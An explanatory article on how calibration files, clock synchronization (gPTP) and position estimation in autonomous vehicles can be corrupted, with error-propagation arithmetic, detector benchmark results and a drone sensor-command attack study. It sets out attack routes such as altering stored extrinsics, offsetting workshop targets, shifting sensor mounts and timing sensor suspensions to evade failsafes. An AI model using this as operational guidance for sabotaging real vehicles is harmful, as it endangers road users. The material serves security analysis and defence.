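# Attacks on calibration, timing and state estimation in autonomous vehicles

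## What does an autonomous vehicle rely on besides its object detectors?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software uses sensor data to do some or all of the driving. Its sensors usually include cameras, radar, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite receiver and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. The best-known part of the software is the object detector, a learned model that finds and locates vehicles, people and other objects in the sensor data. Its output is of little use unless the vehicle also has correct figures for where each sensor points, when each measurement was taken and where the vehicle is. Sensor calibration provides the sensor directions, synchronized clocks provide the measurement times, and state estimation combines measurements over time to estimate the vehicle's position, orientation and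 speed, along with sensor biases.

An adversary who corrupts any of these can mislead the vehicle while every object detector works as designed, so they are part of the vehicle's attack surface, the set of points at which an adversary can influence a system. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, observe that most work has gone into spoofing, feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, and that few people have studied attacks on timing.

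### One camera frame and one LiDAR sweep

The dependence is easiest to see in a modular stack, where separate programs handle separate jobs. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a useful example because its documentation describes each step the data goes through.

A camera typically captures 30 to 60 frames a second and a LiDAR 10 to 20 sweeps. A sweep takes up to 100 milliseconds, so its points are captured at different times. Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design* has the LiDAR driver record, for every point, the nanoseconds since the sweep began. Even at capture, the stack relies on the intrinsic calibration being correct. These are the parameters that describe one sensor's own geometry or response, such as a camera's focal length. According to MathWorks' *What Is Lidar Camera Calibration?*, a LiDAR's manufacturer determines them in advance, so the carmaker gets them from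 a supplier.

The stack also assumes that each message's timestamp equals the moment of capture. The sensor, or the computer attached to it, stamps each message from a local clock, and stamps from different machines are comparable only if their clocks agree. Vehicles usually synchronize these clocks with the protocol gPTP (IEEE 802.1AS), in which one clock on the network, the grandmaster, distributes the time and the others adjust to it. The required precision is often finer than a microsecond. Shahriar and colleagues point out that gPTP has no built-in cryptographic authentication, because its designers wanted predictable timing and did not plan for an adversary.

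The stack then has to correct for the vehicle's motion. A car at 20 metres per second covers two metres during a 100-millisecond sweep, so the raw points are measured from many slightly different places. Autoware's distortion corrector shifts each point to undo this, using the point's timestamp, the vehicle's speed and the rotation rate from the IMU. Another program merges the sweeps from all the LiDARs and converts them to the vehicle's coordinates. The correction relies on the vehicle's measured motion being accurate, and it changes the data before any detector receives them.

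Merging sensors also takes extrinsic calibration, the rotation and translation that relate one sensor to another sensor or to the vehicle body. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, write the step from a camera pixel to a point in space as

p = R (K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ · D) + d

Here (u, v) is the pixel, D is the depth of whatever appears there, K is the matrix of intrinsic parameters, and R and d are the camera's rotation and offset relative to the vehicle. The result p is the position in the vehicle's coordinates. Placing a LiDAR point on a camera image uses similar geometry in reverse. The pixel and depth are new in every frame, but the vehicle normally reads K, R and d from a file.

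Autoware keeps the extrinsic values in two such files. One gives the position and angle of each sensor within the sensor kit, the assembly that carries them, and so determines how camera and LiDAR relate to each other (sensor-to-sensor calibration). The other places the whole kit on the vehicle, relative to the point on the ground below the centre of the rear axle (sensor-to-vehicle calibration). An error in a camera's entry in the kit file makes LiDAR points land on the wrong pixels. An error in the vehicle file moves all the kit's sensors together, so camera and LiDAR still line up but the entire scene sits at the wrong angle to the wheels. The two calibrations also need different tools. Engineers use calibration boards or matching points for camera and LiDAR, whereas one tool in Autoware's *Calibrating your sensors* uses the ground plane to align a LiDAR with the vehicle. That tool recovers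 roll, pitch and height, but engineers must find heading and horizontal position some other way.

These files are persistent state, which is any value the vehicle keeps and reuses after the data that produced it are gone. Some systems update their own calibration values through online calibration, which re-estimates them from ordinary driving data while the vehicle is in use.

Once both streams are in comparable form, the stack can combine them into one estimate or detection, a process called sensor fusion. It first has to match each camera frame to a LiDAR sweep. Autoware subtracts a stored time offset for each camera and matches on the result. The default offsets range from 10 to 93 milliseconds because each camera fires when the rotating LiDAR reaches that camera's field of view. These offsets are stored in a configuration file, as calibration is. Shahriar and colleagues stress that this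 kind of matching compares reported timestamps and does not use the contents of the images and sweeps. If the timestamps or offsets are wrong, the stack treats data captured at different moments as simultaneous, an error called temporal misalignment.

Detection comes after these steps. PointPainting, one of Autoware's methods, projects the LiDAR points into the camera image, labels each point with what an image detector found there, and passes the labelled points to a 3D detector. If the offset or rotation between the LiDAR and the camera is wrong, the labels go on the wrong points. An engineer who looked only at the output could easily mistake this for a fault in the detector.

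### The vehicle's estimate of itself

A detection gives an object's position relative to the vehicle. The driving software also needs the vehicle's own position and orientation, called the ego pose, to tell whether a detected car is parked or moving and which lane of the map it occupies. Localization is the part of state estimation that places the vehicle in a map or on the Earth. Autoware's default method matches LiDAR sweeps against a stored three-dimensional map. According to Autoware's *Localization component design*, this method has an error of about 10 centimetres, compared with about 10 metres for ordinary satellite positioning, but the estimate may be wrong or unstable without exact timestamps, exact sensor positions, and a map that does not differ greatly from the street. Localization therefore depends on the same clocks and calibration files as sensor fusion.

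Vehicles usually combine these sources with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates an estimate by weighting each new measurement according to its expected error. Suppose the last estimate put the car 49.0 metres past a junction, moving at 10 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts a position of 50.0 metres, with an expected error of 0.2 metres. Map matching now gives 50.5 metres, with an expected error of 0.1 metres. The 0.5-metre difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the innovation. The weights depend on the squares of the expected errors, 0.04 for the prediction and 0.01 for the measurement, so the estimate moves four fifths of the way to the measurement, to 50.4 metres. If the same measurement had an expected error of 0.4 metres, the estimate would move only to 50.1 metres. The result therefore depends on both the measurement and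 its stated error, and the filter does not verify either.

The filter described in ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer package from autoware_core repo* discards any measurement that differs too much from its prediction, relative to the expected errors. In the example, a reading of 50.5 metres is about 2.2 standard deviations from the prediction and would pass a limit of three, while a reading of 52 metres would not. The filter also estimates a yaw bias to compensate for errors in a sensor's mounting angle, so the state estimator does some of the calibration. In the default setup shown in Autoware's *Localization*, the map matcher uses the filter's pose as the starting guess for its next match, so each estimate helps produce the measurement that should correct it.

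The remaining steps depend on these results. Tracking links detections over time and gives each object an identity and a velocity. It relies on accurate values for the time between detections and the vehicle's own movement during that time. Prediction extends the tracks into the future. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, it also uses the shape of the map, so a wrong ego pose can put another car in the wrong lane. Planning chooses a path from the predictions and the ego pose. Control turns the path into steering and braking, using the vehicle's pose and speed, which Autoware requires at least 50 times a second.

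*Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) describes much the same chain in a Level 4 car, which drives without human help under set conditions. In that car, planning takes the car's position directly from localization, so a false position can reach the steering without passing through an object detector.

### What end-to-end models still need

Many developers now replace much of this chain with an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path. The model replaces interfaces that engineers used to write by hand, so it need not list objects, link them into tracks or predict each one separately.

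End-to-end driving models can still take camera calibrations and the vehicle's past motion as inputs. Hashimoto and colleagues define such a model as a function of a sequence of images and the complete set of camera calibrations. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that takes images from several cameras and the vehicle's past motion, and returns a path for about the next six seconds. For Alpamayo 1, *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) lists the inputs as the past trajectory and the four latest frames from each of four cameras, at ten frames per second. Timing still matters because the main visual evidence of another car's speed is how far it moved between frames, and that distance indicates speed only if the interval between frames is right.

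Calibration can still matter to a network that doesn't take it as an input, because the network learns the geometry of the cameras that supplied its training data. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports that performance shifts substantially when identical simulated scenes are viewed through different camera layouts, and that how much it degrades depends strongly on the network's design.

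Hashimoto and colleagues used synthesized images to simulate shifting the cameras one metre along the vehicle, and their model's average path error rose from 0.49 to 6.61 metres. When they kept the shifted images but restored the old extrinsic values in the one place where the network computes positions in space, the error fell to 0.51 metres. The old values were wrong for the shifted cameras, but they worked because the network had become tied to them in training. This matters for attacks because altering a few calibration values, with every pixel unchanged, changed the error about thirteenfold. A competing model trained on many viewpoints stayed at 0.72 metres under the same shift, so not every end-to-end driving model is this sensitive.

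In the same comparison, the model AD-MLP, which receives the vehicle's own status and no images, had the lowest path error, 0.29 metres. This result partly reflects the benchmark, which scores plans against recorded driving, but it also suggests that a network can derive much of a plan from the vehicle's own motion.

Ego pose is the input a network can most plausibly estimate for itself. *DriveVGGT* (2025) estimates it from camera images because satellite positioning and IMU data can be noisy or missing, but it still takes the camera-to-vehicle calibration as a fixed, known input.

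Waymo's robotaxis fall between the two designs, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls their model a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and still outputs objects. A slide by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also lists "ADV history" as an input, presumably the vehicle's own past motion. Waymo (2026) rejects purely end-to-end driving and runs a separate AI-based system that monitors every path the main system proposes. How much such a monitor helps against corrupted calibration, clocks or pose depends on whether it uses the same calibration, clocks or pose as the main system.

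### Faults, adversaries and levels of access

Any of these values can go wrong by accident. A kerb strike can knock a camera out of line, a clock can drift, and a tunnel can block satellite signals. Engineers treat harm from such faults as a matter of safety and harm from an adversary as a matter of security. The corrupted value may be identical in both cases, but the reasoning about it differs. A safety engineer can ask how often a sensor shifts by half a degree and whether two sensors are likely to shift at once. An adversary can choose the size of the error, keep it just below the limit of a check, wait for a bad moment and corrupt two sources so that they agree, so failure rates are of little help in assessing an attack. Security engineers in the car industry instead use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure in the standard ISO/SAE 21434 for listing assets, attack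 paths, impact and feasibility, and deriving risk.

Feasibility depends above all on access, and a useful way to sort access is by what the attacker can change.

An attacker with external access controls only signals and objects outside the vehicle. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, covers such attacks, including satellite spoofing, injected LiDAR returns, radar jamming and electromagnetic interference. The attacker cannot write to a calibration file, but can influence whatever the vehicle estimates from its surroundings: its ego pose, its online calibration if it has one, and its clock if that takes its time from satellites. Zhang and colleagues stress that disturbing a sensor does not necessarily change how the vehicle moves, because the error must first persist through fusion and the later modules. The survey excludes end-to-end stacks, so its conclusions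 apply to the modular design.

An attacker with access to the vehicle's internal network can read, intercept and insert messages between its computers. Shahriar and colleagues identify three assumptions that then fail: that the synchronized time is genuine, that sensor computers timestamp their data accurately, and that the messaging software delivers authentic and fresh data. The attacker doesn't need to alter any images or LiDAR points, so checks for manipulated content don't detect the attack.

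An attacker can gain maintenance and supply access through a workshop, a supplier or a software update. Shahriar and colleagues treat malicious maintenance staff, insecure updates and implants added during manufacturing mainly as ways onto the network. They can be, but a person who can service or update the vehicle may also be able to change what it stores, including extrinsic values, camera time offsets, maps, the filter's expected errors and the software itself. That person may not need a connection to the vehicle while it drives. Much of this tampering also looks the same as legitimate service, because a workshop that replaces a camera has good reason to write new calibration values.

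## How large a driving error can a small calibration, clock or position error cause?

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres of free space on each side. An error well below that is usually harmless. An error of 0.8 metres puts the car on the lane line, or makes the software place another car there.

### From degrees and milliseconds to metres

If a sensor's stored heading is wrong by an angle θ (a yaw error), an object at range R appears R·tan θ metres to one side of its true position.

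| Yaw error | at 20 m | at 50 m | at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.17 m | 0.44 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.35 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| 3° | 1.05 m | 2.62 m | 5.24 m |

An error of one degree therefore uses up the 0.8-metre margin at a distance of 50 metres. At 100 metres the error is half a lane, so a car in the middle of its lane appears to straddle the line. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes a similar case on a motorway, where a yaw error makes a car 100 metres ahead appear to be in the neighbouring lane.

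The sideways error shrinks as the vehicle approaches an object, but this makes a stationary object appear to move. If the vehicle approaches a stopped car at 30 metres per second with a one-degree error, the offset falls from 1.75 metres to zero in 3.3 seconds, so the stopped car seems to drift sideways at about half a metre per second.

An error in a sensor's stored position shifts every object by the same amount, near or far. Beyond about six metres, a one-degree rotation error displaces objects more than a ten-centimetre position error does. Pitch errors can be worse than yaw errors for a single camera that estimates distance from the point where a car meets a flat road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, that point lies 1.7 degrees below the horizon for a car 50 metres away. A one-degree pitch error changes the angle to 0.7 or 2.7 degrees, and the estimated distance becomes about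 120 or 32 metres.

A clock error displaces an object by the error multiplied by the object's speed relative to the vehicle. If the vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, a 50-millisecond error displaces a stationary object by 1.5 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed by 3 metres, but it has almost no effect on a car ahead travelling at the same speed. Most of this displacement is along the road, where there is more room for error than sideways. In a bend, however, a vehicle turning at 20 degrees per second rotates by one degree in 50 milliseconds, so late data also have the one-degree yaw error shown in the table until the vehicle straightens out.

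A clock error that changes between frames also causes errors in measured speed. An object that comes 3 metres closer in 100 milliseconds is approaching at 30 metres per second. If the timestamps put 150 milliseconds between the two frames, the software calculates 20 metres per second.

LiDAR and camera data can be misaligned in time even without an attacker. *CATS-V2V* (2025), which presents a dataset of real driving, compares ways of pairing LiDAR sweeps with camera frames. When the pairing used timestamps alone, the LiDAR and camera outlines of an object overlapped by 0.37 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Pairing each object with the camera frame closest to the average time of its own LiDAR points raised the overlap to 0.46.

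An error in the estimated ego pose can move the vehicle off its intended path. If the position estimate is 0.8 metres too far to the left, a controller that keeps the estimate in the middle of the lane steers the real car 0.8 metres to the right, onto the line. This can happen even when the sensors measure every neighbouring car correctly. Map matching usually has an error of about 10 centimetres, which leaves most of the margin between the car and the line, so an attacker has to add several times that error to push the car onto the line.

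### What miscalibration does to current detectors

Most of the measurements come from nuScenes, a benchmark of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore with data from six cameras and a LiDAR. It counts a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, and it uses several distance limits from 0.5 to 4 metres. Mean average precision (mAP) averages the results over those limits and over object classes. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here, and higher is better.

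In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the camera poses of a camera–LiDAR detector and left the LiDAR unchanged. Errors of half a degree and 5 centimetres lowered its NDS from 73.2 to 70.8, and one degree and 10 centimetres lowered it to 67.9. A version with an extra module that learns to align the two sensors' features dropped less, from 74.8 to 71.6 under the larger error. The paper cites earlier work for calibration drift of 0.5 to 2 degrees in deployed systems, so errors of this size can arise from ordinary use.

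A five-point loss is modest, probably in part because of which sensor was disturbed. Tahiraj and colleagues tested four leading nuScenes detectors with a three-degree yaw error in the LiDAR, and then with an opposite three-degree error in the camera. The error between the two sensors was the same in both tests, but performance dropped substantially only when the LiDAR was misaligned. These detectors get most of their position information from the LiDAR, so a yaw error there rotates nearly every position they report. An experiment that disturbs only the cameras therefore tests the milder case.

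Camera-only detectors have no LiDAR data to limit the effect of camera calibration errors. The widely used BEVFormer projects points in space into each image and reads the image features there, so wrong extrinsic values make it read the wrong part of the image. In *NCGR*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five of its six cameras random errors of up to 15 degrees about each axis and 10 centimetres along each axis, and its NDS fell from 51.8 to 28.0. With their correction method, the score was 39.7. A camera would normally drift far less than 15 degrees, and with rotation errors limited to three degrees, BEVFormer still scored 47.2.

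The paper's supplementary tests include both errors that changed with every sample and errors that stayed fixed at the maximum size for each camera, a comparison that matters for stored calibration. At three degrees the constant error looks much worse, with an NDS of 41.8 against 47.2, but random errors with a three-degree limit average only half that size. A fairer comparison is with random errors of up to six degrees, which average three degrees. The mAP is 28.0 for those and 29.2 for the constant three-degree error, so for finding objects the size of the error seems to matter much more than whether it changes.

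The constant calibration error affected BEVFormer's speed estimates less than the changing ones did. For the objects it still matched, the average speed error was 0.39 metres per second with correct calibration, 0.42 with the constant error and 0.55 with the changing ones. An altered calibration file produces a constant error, so the detector puts objects in the wrong places but they still move in a fairly believable way.

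Models that draw lane lines and road edges from camera images can lose even more accuracy. In *MapLightning* (2026), the largest random rotation errors tested on nuScenes cut the mAP of a projection-based map model from 26.7 to 12.8, and the largest translation errors cut it to 7.5. The paper's own model stayed at 35.3 because it doesn't use extrinsic values, so a wrong calibration file doesn't affect it. The test doesn't show that the model would stay accurate if someone physically turned a camera, because the images never changed.

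Replacing bad values automatically is difficult. *CalibSwitch* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) estimates the camera–LiDAR transform from current images and LiDAR points without a numerical starting value, but its average error is 5.9 degrees and 25 centimetres, larger than many of the errors discussed above. A fixed detector scored 1.43 mAP points higher when the system adopted only selected estimates, about one in ten, than when it adopted all of them.

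There is less evidence about effects on the planned path. Hashimoto and colleagues tested DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, under simulated changes of camera viewpoint. Tilting the view by five degrees increased its average path error from 0.57 to 0.67 metres. Raising the cameras by one metre increased the error to 1.46 metres and the share of planned paths that ended in a collision from 0.08% to 0.81%. These tests changed the viewpoint without falsifying the calibration, so they show how sensitive a planner can be to camera geometry but don't measure the effect of a false calibration file.

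The calibration errors in the detector and map experiments were random, or fixed in size with a random direction. An adversary would instead choose the axis and direction that make a particular car appear to be in a particular lane, whatever the effect on the thousands of other objects in the average. A five-point loss of NDS is therefore not an upper bound on what a one-degree error can do. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 routines for injecting sensor faults at four levels of severity. It also cites an older tool, DriveFI, that searches for the faults with the greatest effect on safety, which is closer to what an attacker would do. The calibration experiments above did not attempt such a search.

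### How an error gets from a sensor to the road

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues use a System Error Propagation Graph to trace errors from the attack to the vehicle's movement, whereas detection scores measure errors only at the detector's output. The graph's nodes are physical attacks, errors inside the vehicle's software, and consequences such as a collision or hard braking. A link between nodes can carry a condition that must hold before the error passes. For a spoofed satellite signal, one condition is that satellite positioning dominates the fused position estimate.

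The nodes also have attributes. Precision is how well the attacker controls the error, from low (uncontrolled) to high (accurate and reliable). Continuity is how steadily the attacker can keep it up, from low (a single frame) to high (every frame). Other attributes record the error's size, whether the target is moving, whether the error changes over time and how near to the vehicle it takes effect. Rules keep the ratings consistent. For instance, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most medium continuity.

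Two experts draw each graph separately and then settle their differences. Fifteen researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every criterion. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. This criticism is fair because the method is qualitative and gives no probabilities. Analysts can use it to identify the step at which an attack is likely to fail, but not to estimate how often a vehicle would crash.

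The survey found that localization errors spread to object detection, trajectory prediction and planning, because all of these use the ego pose. They can affect detection through the motion correction applied to LiDAR points. An earlier attack used false satellite positions to distort the points this way, but according to the survey it is probably impractical, because the attacker would need the victim's own LiDAR data to design it.

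The survey also includes three proof-of-concept experiments on the nuScenes dataset. The researchers connected a camera–LiDAR detector (BEVFusion), a tracker (AB3DMOT) and a trajectory predictor (Trajectron++), and injected errors directly into the data.

The localization experiment shifted the ego pose by less than one metre before detection and tracking, which made every other vehicle's path appear displaced. In the illustrated case, the predictor wrongly forecast that another car would accelerate towards the ego vehicle, even though the detector and tracker were working correctly. Such a forecast could make a planner brake or swerve for no reason.

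In another experiment, delaying the LiDAR by one second made the detector misplace objects and miss a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. One second is a long delay, but Shahriar and colleagues delayed the LiDAR by a single frame and cut mAP by up to 88.5%.

The remaining experiment changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and dropped the old one. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car had no predicted path.

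These results show that such failures can happen. The localization result is one illustrated case under one shift, with no success rate, and the experiments did not include a planner or a moving vehicle. The survey warns that a simple chain of research models can misrepresent a real stack. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths trajectories before prediction and may skip prediction for objects that move too slowly. It also relies mainly on lane information unless the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Any of these could suppress the false acceleration.

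### When later steps dampen an error and when they amplify it

Fusion reduces an error if another source supplies the correct value and has enough weight. For example, a camera may still detect a car that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data. Researchers tested only 4 of the 59 detection and localization attacks in the survey against fusion. Many published attacks may therefore be weaker in practice than they look.

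Filtering over time reduces the effect of short errors. A simplified Kalman filter might move its estimate one fifth of the way to each new measurement, ten times a second. A single measurement that is wrong by one metre then shifts the estimate by 20 centimetres, and the next correct measurements pull it back. If the same error persists for a second, the estimate ends up 89 centimetres off, which is more than the free space beside the car. This is why the survey's analysis puts so much weight on continuity. Tracking similarly tolerates an occasional missed detection, so it can keep tracking a false object through the frames in which an attack fails.

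Small errors tend to start growing where software turns positions into speeds and speeds into forecasts. Under the survey's rules, an error can cause a prediction error only if it is present in every frame and changes over time. A constant half-metre error in the ego pose shifts all the tracks by half a metre but doesn't change their speeds. If the error grows from zero to half a metre in half a second, everything around the vehicle, including parked cars, appears to gain a false speed of one metre per second. In a simple forecast three seconds ahead, that becomes a position error of three metres. Hard limits can also amplify an error, since a few extra centimetres can place a car in the wrong lane on the map.

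An attacker who spoofs a sensor from outside has to work to maintain an error in every frame and to make it change. A wrong yaw angle in a calibration file affects every frame without further effort from the attacker, and the displacement it causes changes with the distance to the object. In the earlier example of the stopped car, the one-degree error produced a sideways drift of about half a metre per second, so a three-second forecast would predict that the car moves about 1.6 metres sideways.

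## How can sensor calibration be corrupted, and has anyone shown it?

In the experiments above, researchers introduced the calibration errors into their own software. An attacker has to introduce an error into someone else's vehicle, and the ways to do that depend on how the vehicle is calibrated.

### Calibration with targets

In a factory or workshop, engineers place an object of known shape, usually a flat board with a printed checkerboard, where both the camera and the LiDAR can measure it. Software finds the pattern's corners in the image and the board's surface and edges in the LiDAR points. Since the board's maker fixed how the pattern sits on the board, the software can work out where each corner lies in the LiDAR's coordinates. It then looks for the extrinsic transform T from LiDAR to camera that minimizes

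Σₖ ‖uₖ − π(K, T Xₖ)‖²

Here uₖ is the pixel where corner k appears, Xₖ is the same corner's position in the LiDAR's coordinates, and π projects a point onto the image using the intrinsic matrix K. The sum is small when every corner projects close to its pixel uₖ.

The formula takes K as given. *End-to-End Lidar-Camera Self-Calibration for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that engineers normally calibrate the camera first and the camera–LiDAR pair second, so an error in K carries over into T. Someone who altered a camera's intrinsic values could therefore corrupt a later extrinsic calibration, even if that calibration is itself done correctly.

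Calibration with targets is very accurate, but it needs special boards, a controlled space and trained people. Vibration and heat shift the sensors once the vehicle is in use. *SynCalib* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that bringing every vehicle back for recalibration costs too much, and this is the main reason for accepting the somewhat lower accuracy of online calibration.

### Calibration on the road

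An ordinary street has no board with known corners. Online calibration relies instead on features that ought to coincide in the two sensors' data, such as the edges of objects or their distances. In general form, it looks for

T* = argmin over T of (1/N) Σᵢ M( f(Iᵢ), g(Pᵢ), T )

where Iᵢ and Pᵢ are an image and a LiDAR sweep from the same moment, f and g extract comparable features from them, and M measures how badly the features disagree when T projects the LiDAR points onto the image.

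Borer, Tschirner and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Online Extrinsic Calibration of Fisheye Camera and LiDAR*, use distance as the feature. A neural network estimates the depth of each pixel, and the LiDAR measures the distance of the points that land on those pixels. Their M is the negative of the mutual information,

MI = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b)

where a and b are the two sets of distances and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of values is. If T is right, one distance is a good guide to the other and MI is high. They tested the method on a single 20-minute drive, mostly suburban, using 25 image–sweep pairs from a three-minute stretch for each estimate. Starting from errors of 5 or 10 degrees, the average rotation error came down to less than 0.2 degrees. Starting from 25 degrees, only 36 of 100 attempts succeeded, but the software correctly recognized all 64 failures.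 It did so by checking that MI was high, that its slope was close to zero and that its peak was sharp.

Other methods train a network to find the correction. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations*, report accurate calibration in 88% of cases on the driving dataset KITTI and 99% on nuScenes, even from large starting errors. Figures like these call for caution because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the public datasets contain very few sensor arrangements, so a network can do well by memorizing what a normal projection looks like.

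Zhu and colleagues tested this by physically moving the sensors on a test rig. They used CMRNext, a network that matches LiDAR points to pixels and then solves for T. With a 32-beam spinning LiDAR and conventional training, CMRNext's mean rotation error was 0.38 degrees in the original position, and 5.03 and 3.17 degrees after two slight displacements. The medians after displacement were only 1.21 and 1.58 degrees, so some very bad estimates caused much of the increase. Training on many synthetic sensor arrangements lowered the two means to 1.52 and 1.73 degrees, still more than the one degree that uses up the lane margin at 50 metres. The displacements had little effect with a different LiDAR. The errors with the 32-beam LiDAR still matter for security, because a vehicle needs online calibration to work when someone has moved a sensor.

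### Scenes that leave the answer open

Near the minimum, a small change δ in the six numbers that make up T raises the objective by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives. If H has an eigenvalue close to zero, changing T in the corresponding direction barely raises the objective, so that part of the calibration is not determined by the data.

When everything in view is about 20 metres away, turning the LiDAR by one degree shifts its points in the image by almost exactly as much as moving it 35 centimetres sideways, so the software can compensate for an error in one by introducing an error in the other. A mixture of near and far objects removes the ambiguity, because a sideways movement shifts near objects more. The scene also needs edges that run in several directions, because vertical edges alone, such as lamp posts, give little information about the LiDAR's height.

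Zhu and colleagues report a scene with unevenly distributed edges where their rig's calibration estimate was off by 28 centimetres and 1.6 degrees, even though the edges looked aligned. In another case, the sparse spinning LiDAR gave a rotation accurate to within a third of a degree but a position 34 centimetres off. They left forests and other heavily vegetated scenes out of their training data because these have few distinct shapes.

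Even in a good scene, an online method cannot easily distinguish an intrinsic error from an extrinsic one, so it may compensate for a wrong focal length by changing T (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025, *Cal or No Cal?*). Comparing two sensors also doesn't reveal which of them has moved. According to *FlowCalib*, by Tahiraj and colleagues, developers usually train calibration networks on artificial errors in the LiDAR's alignment, so the networks learn to correct the LiDAR even when the camera is at fault. LiDAR rotation errors did much more damage to detectors than camera ones, so an attacker who knocked a camera out of line might get the vehicle to turn a mild error into a serious one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

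### The routes to corruption

Cryptographic integrity protection attaches a signature or keyed code to data so that a computer can verify that nobody without the key has changed the data. It is the obvious defence for a stored file, but it addresses only part of the problem.

| Route | Access needed | Would integrity protection stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing stored values | Write access through the internal network, a workshop or an update | Yes, unless the attacker can also sign |
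| False workshop calibration | The calibration tool, the target or the space around the car | No |
| Moving a sensor | Physical contact with the vehicle | No |
| Rewriting a sensor's own settings | The wiring between sensor and computer, by contact or by interference | Only if it covers commands to the sensor |
| Biasing an online estimator | Objects or signals outside the vehicle | No |

Changing the stored calibration values gives an attacker the most control, because they can choose the exact angle and axis of the error. Signing the calibration file works well against this if only the manufacturer can sign and the vehicle verifies the file every time it loads it. The signed data should also identify the vehicle, the sensor and the version, or an attacker could restore a genuine but outdated file. Online calibration is harder to protect because a vehicle that updates its own values needs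 its own signing key, and an attacker who controls the computer that holds the key can get a false value signed.

In a false workshop calibration, the tool gets a wrong result and stores it properly. A misplaced target board hardly matters if it is used to align a camera with a LiDAR, because both sensors measure the same board. But if the tool aligns a sensor with the vehicle and relies on the board being at a set place, a board 3 metres ahead and 5 centimetres too far to one side causes a yaw error of about one degree. A signature on the stored value would not reveal this error, but an independent measurement could, such as a comparison with the direction in which the car actually travels.

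Physically moving a sensor makes its stored calibration wrong without changing any files. If the sensor's mounting points are 10 centimetres apart, shifting one of them by 1.7 millimetres turns the sensor by one degree. The attacker has poor control over the result, though, because a person standing beside a car can't easily measure half a degree. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues' error graph, this attack has low precision and high continuity. It would suit someone who wants the car to drive badly better than someone who wants it to detect a particular false object in a particular lane.

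The experiments on detectors and planners tested the effects of wrong values already in place. None showed an attacker getting those values into a production car by any of these three routes, so that part of the risk is inferred from how the systems work.

### Rewriting a sensor's settings

The best evidence about a sensor's own settings comes from drones. In *ConfuSense*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2025) attacked the inertial sensors that a drone uses to stay level. These sensors take commands over the same wires that carry their measurements, usually without authentication. A single message can suspend the sensor or lower its measurement rate, and the new setting remains after the attacker has gone.

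On a test bench, the researchers changed a sensor's settings in two ways, first with a malicious component on the same wires and then with electromagnetic interference from 10 centimetres away. They also suspended four sensor models in three flight controllers running ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. The effects differed a good deal:

- One model stopped sending data altogether, and the Kalman filter stalled with it, because ArduPilot runs the estimate only when inertial data arrive.
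- Another returned a constant, impossible reading. ArduPilot accepted it and estimated that a controller lying still on a table was flipping over.
- A third also returned constant values, and the filter slowed from 400 to 100 updates a second.
- In the last, only the accelerometer fell silent. The filter continued at its normal rate with the last acceleration it had received.

In a separate test with a small hovering drone, suspending the sensor made it crash.

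Erba and colleagues found the deviation of more than 30 metres in simulation. They flew a simulated drone in a straight line at a height of 50 metres and interfered with its inertial data for one second, repeating each version 11 times. When the drone kept receiving its last reading, ArduPilot's failsafe took about five seconds on average to respond but landed it safely every time. Constant false readings from one of the sensor models triggered the failsafe after 1.2 seconds, but the drone still crashed in every run. When data was missing, the failsafe never triggered and the drone crashed every time, after straying up to 138 metres in one horizontal direction. The 138-metre figure is the least certain, because the simulator could not run without sensor data and the researchers had to imitate the gap by slowing the sensor down.

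They also trained a program to time the interruptions. In simulation, it pushed the drone left or right of its course without setting off the failsafe. The program needed the drone's current position, speed and orientation, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Erba and colleagues say the attack applies to any system with similar sensors, including autonomous vehicles, but they did not test it on a car. Parts of it should work there. If a car's inertial sensor accepts unauthenticated commands, an attacker who reaches its wiring can change the settings once and leave, and signing the calibration file would not prevent this. Monitoring the main computer may not help much. One published drone monitor looks for unusual access to the controller's hardware addresses. Its accuracy was almost 100% in normal operation but only 0.02% while the sensor was suspended, because the controller kept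 querying the sensor as usual.

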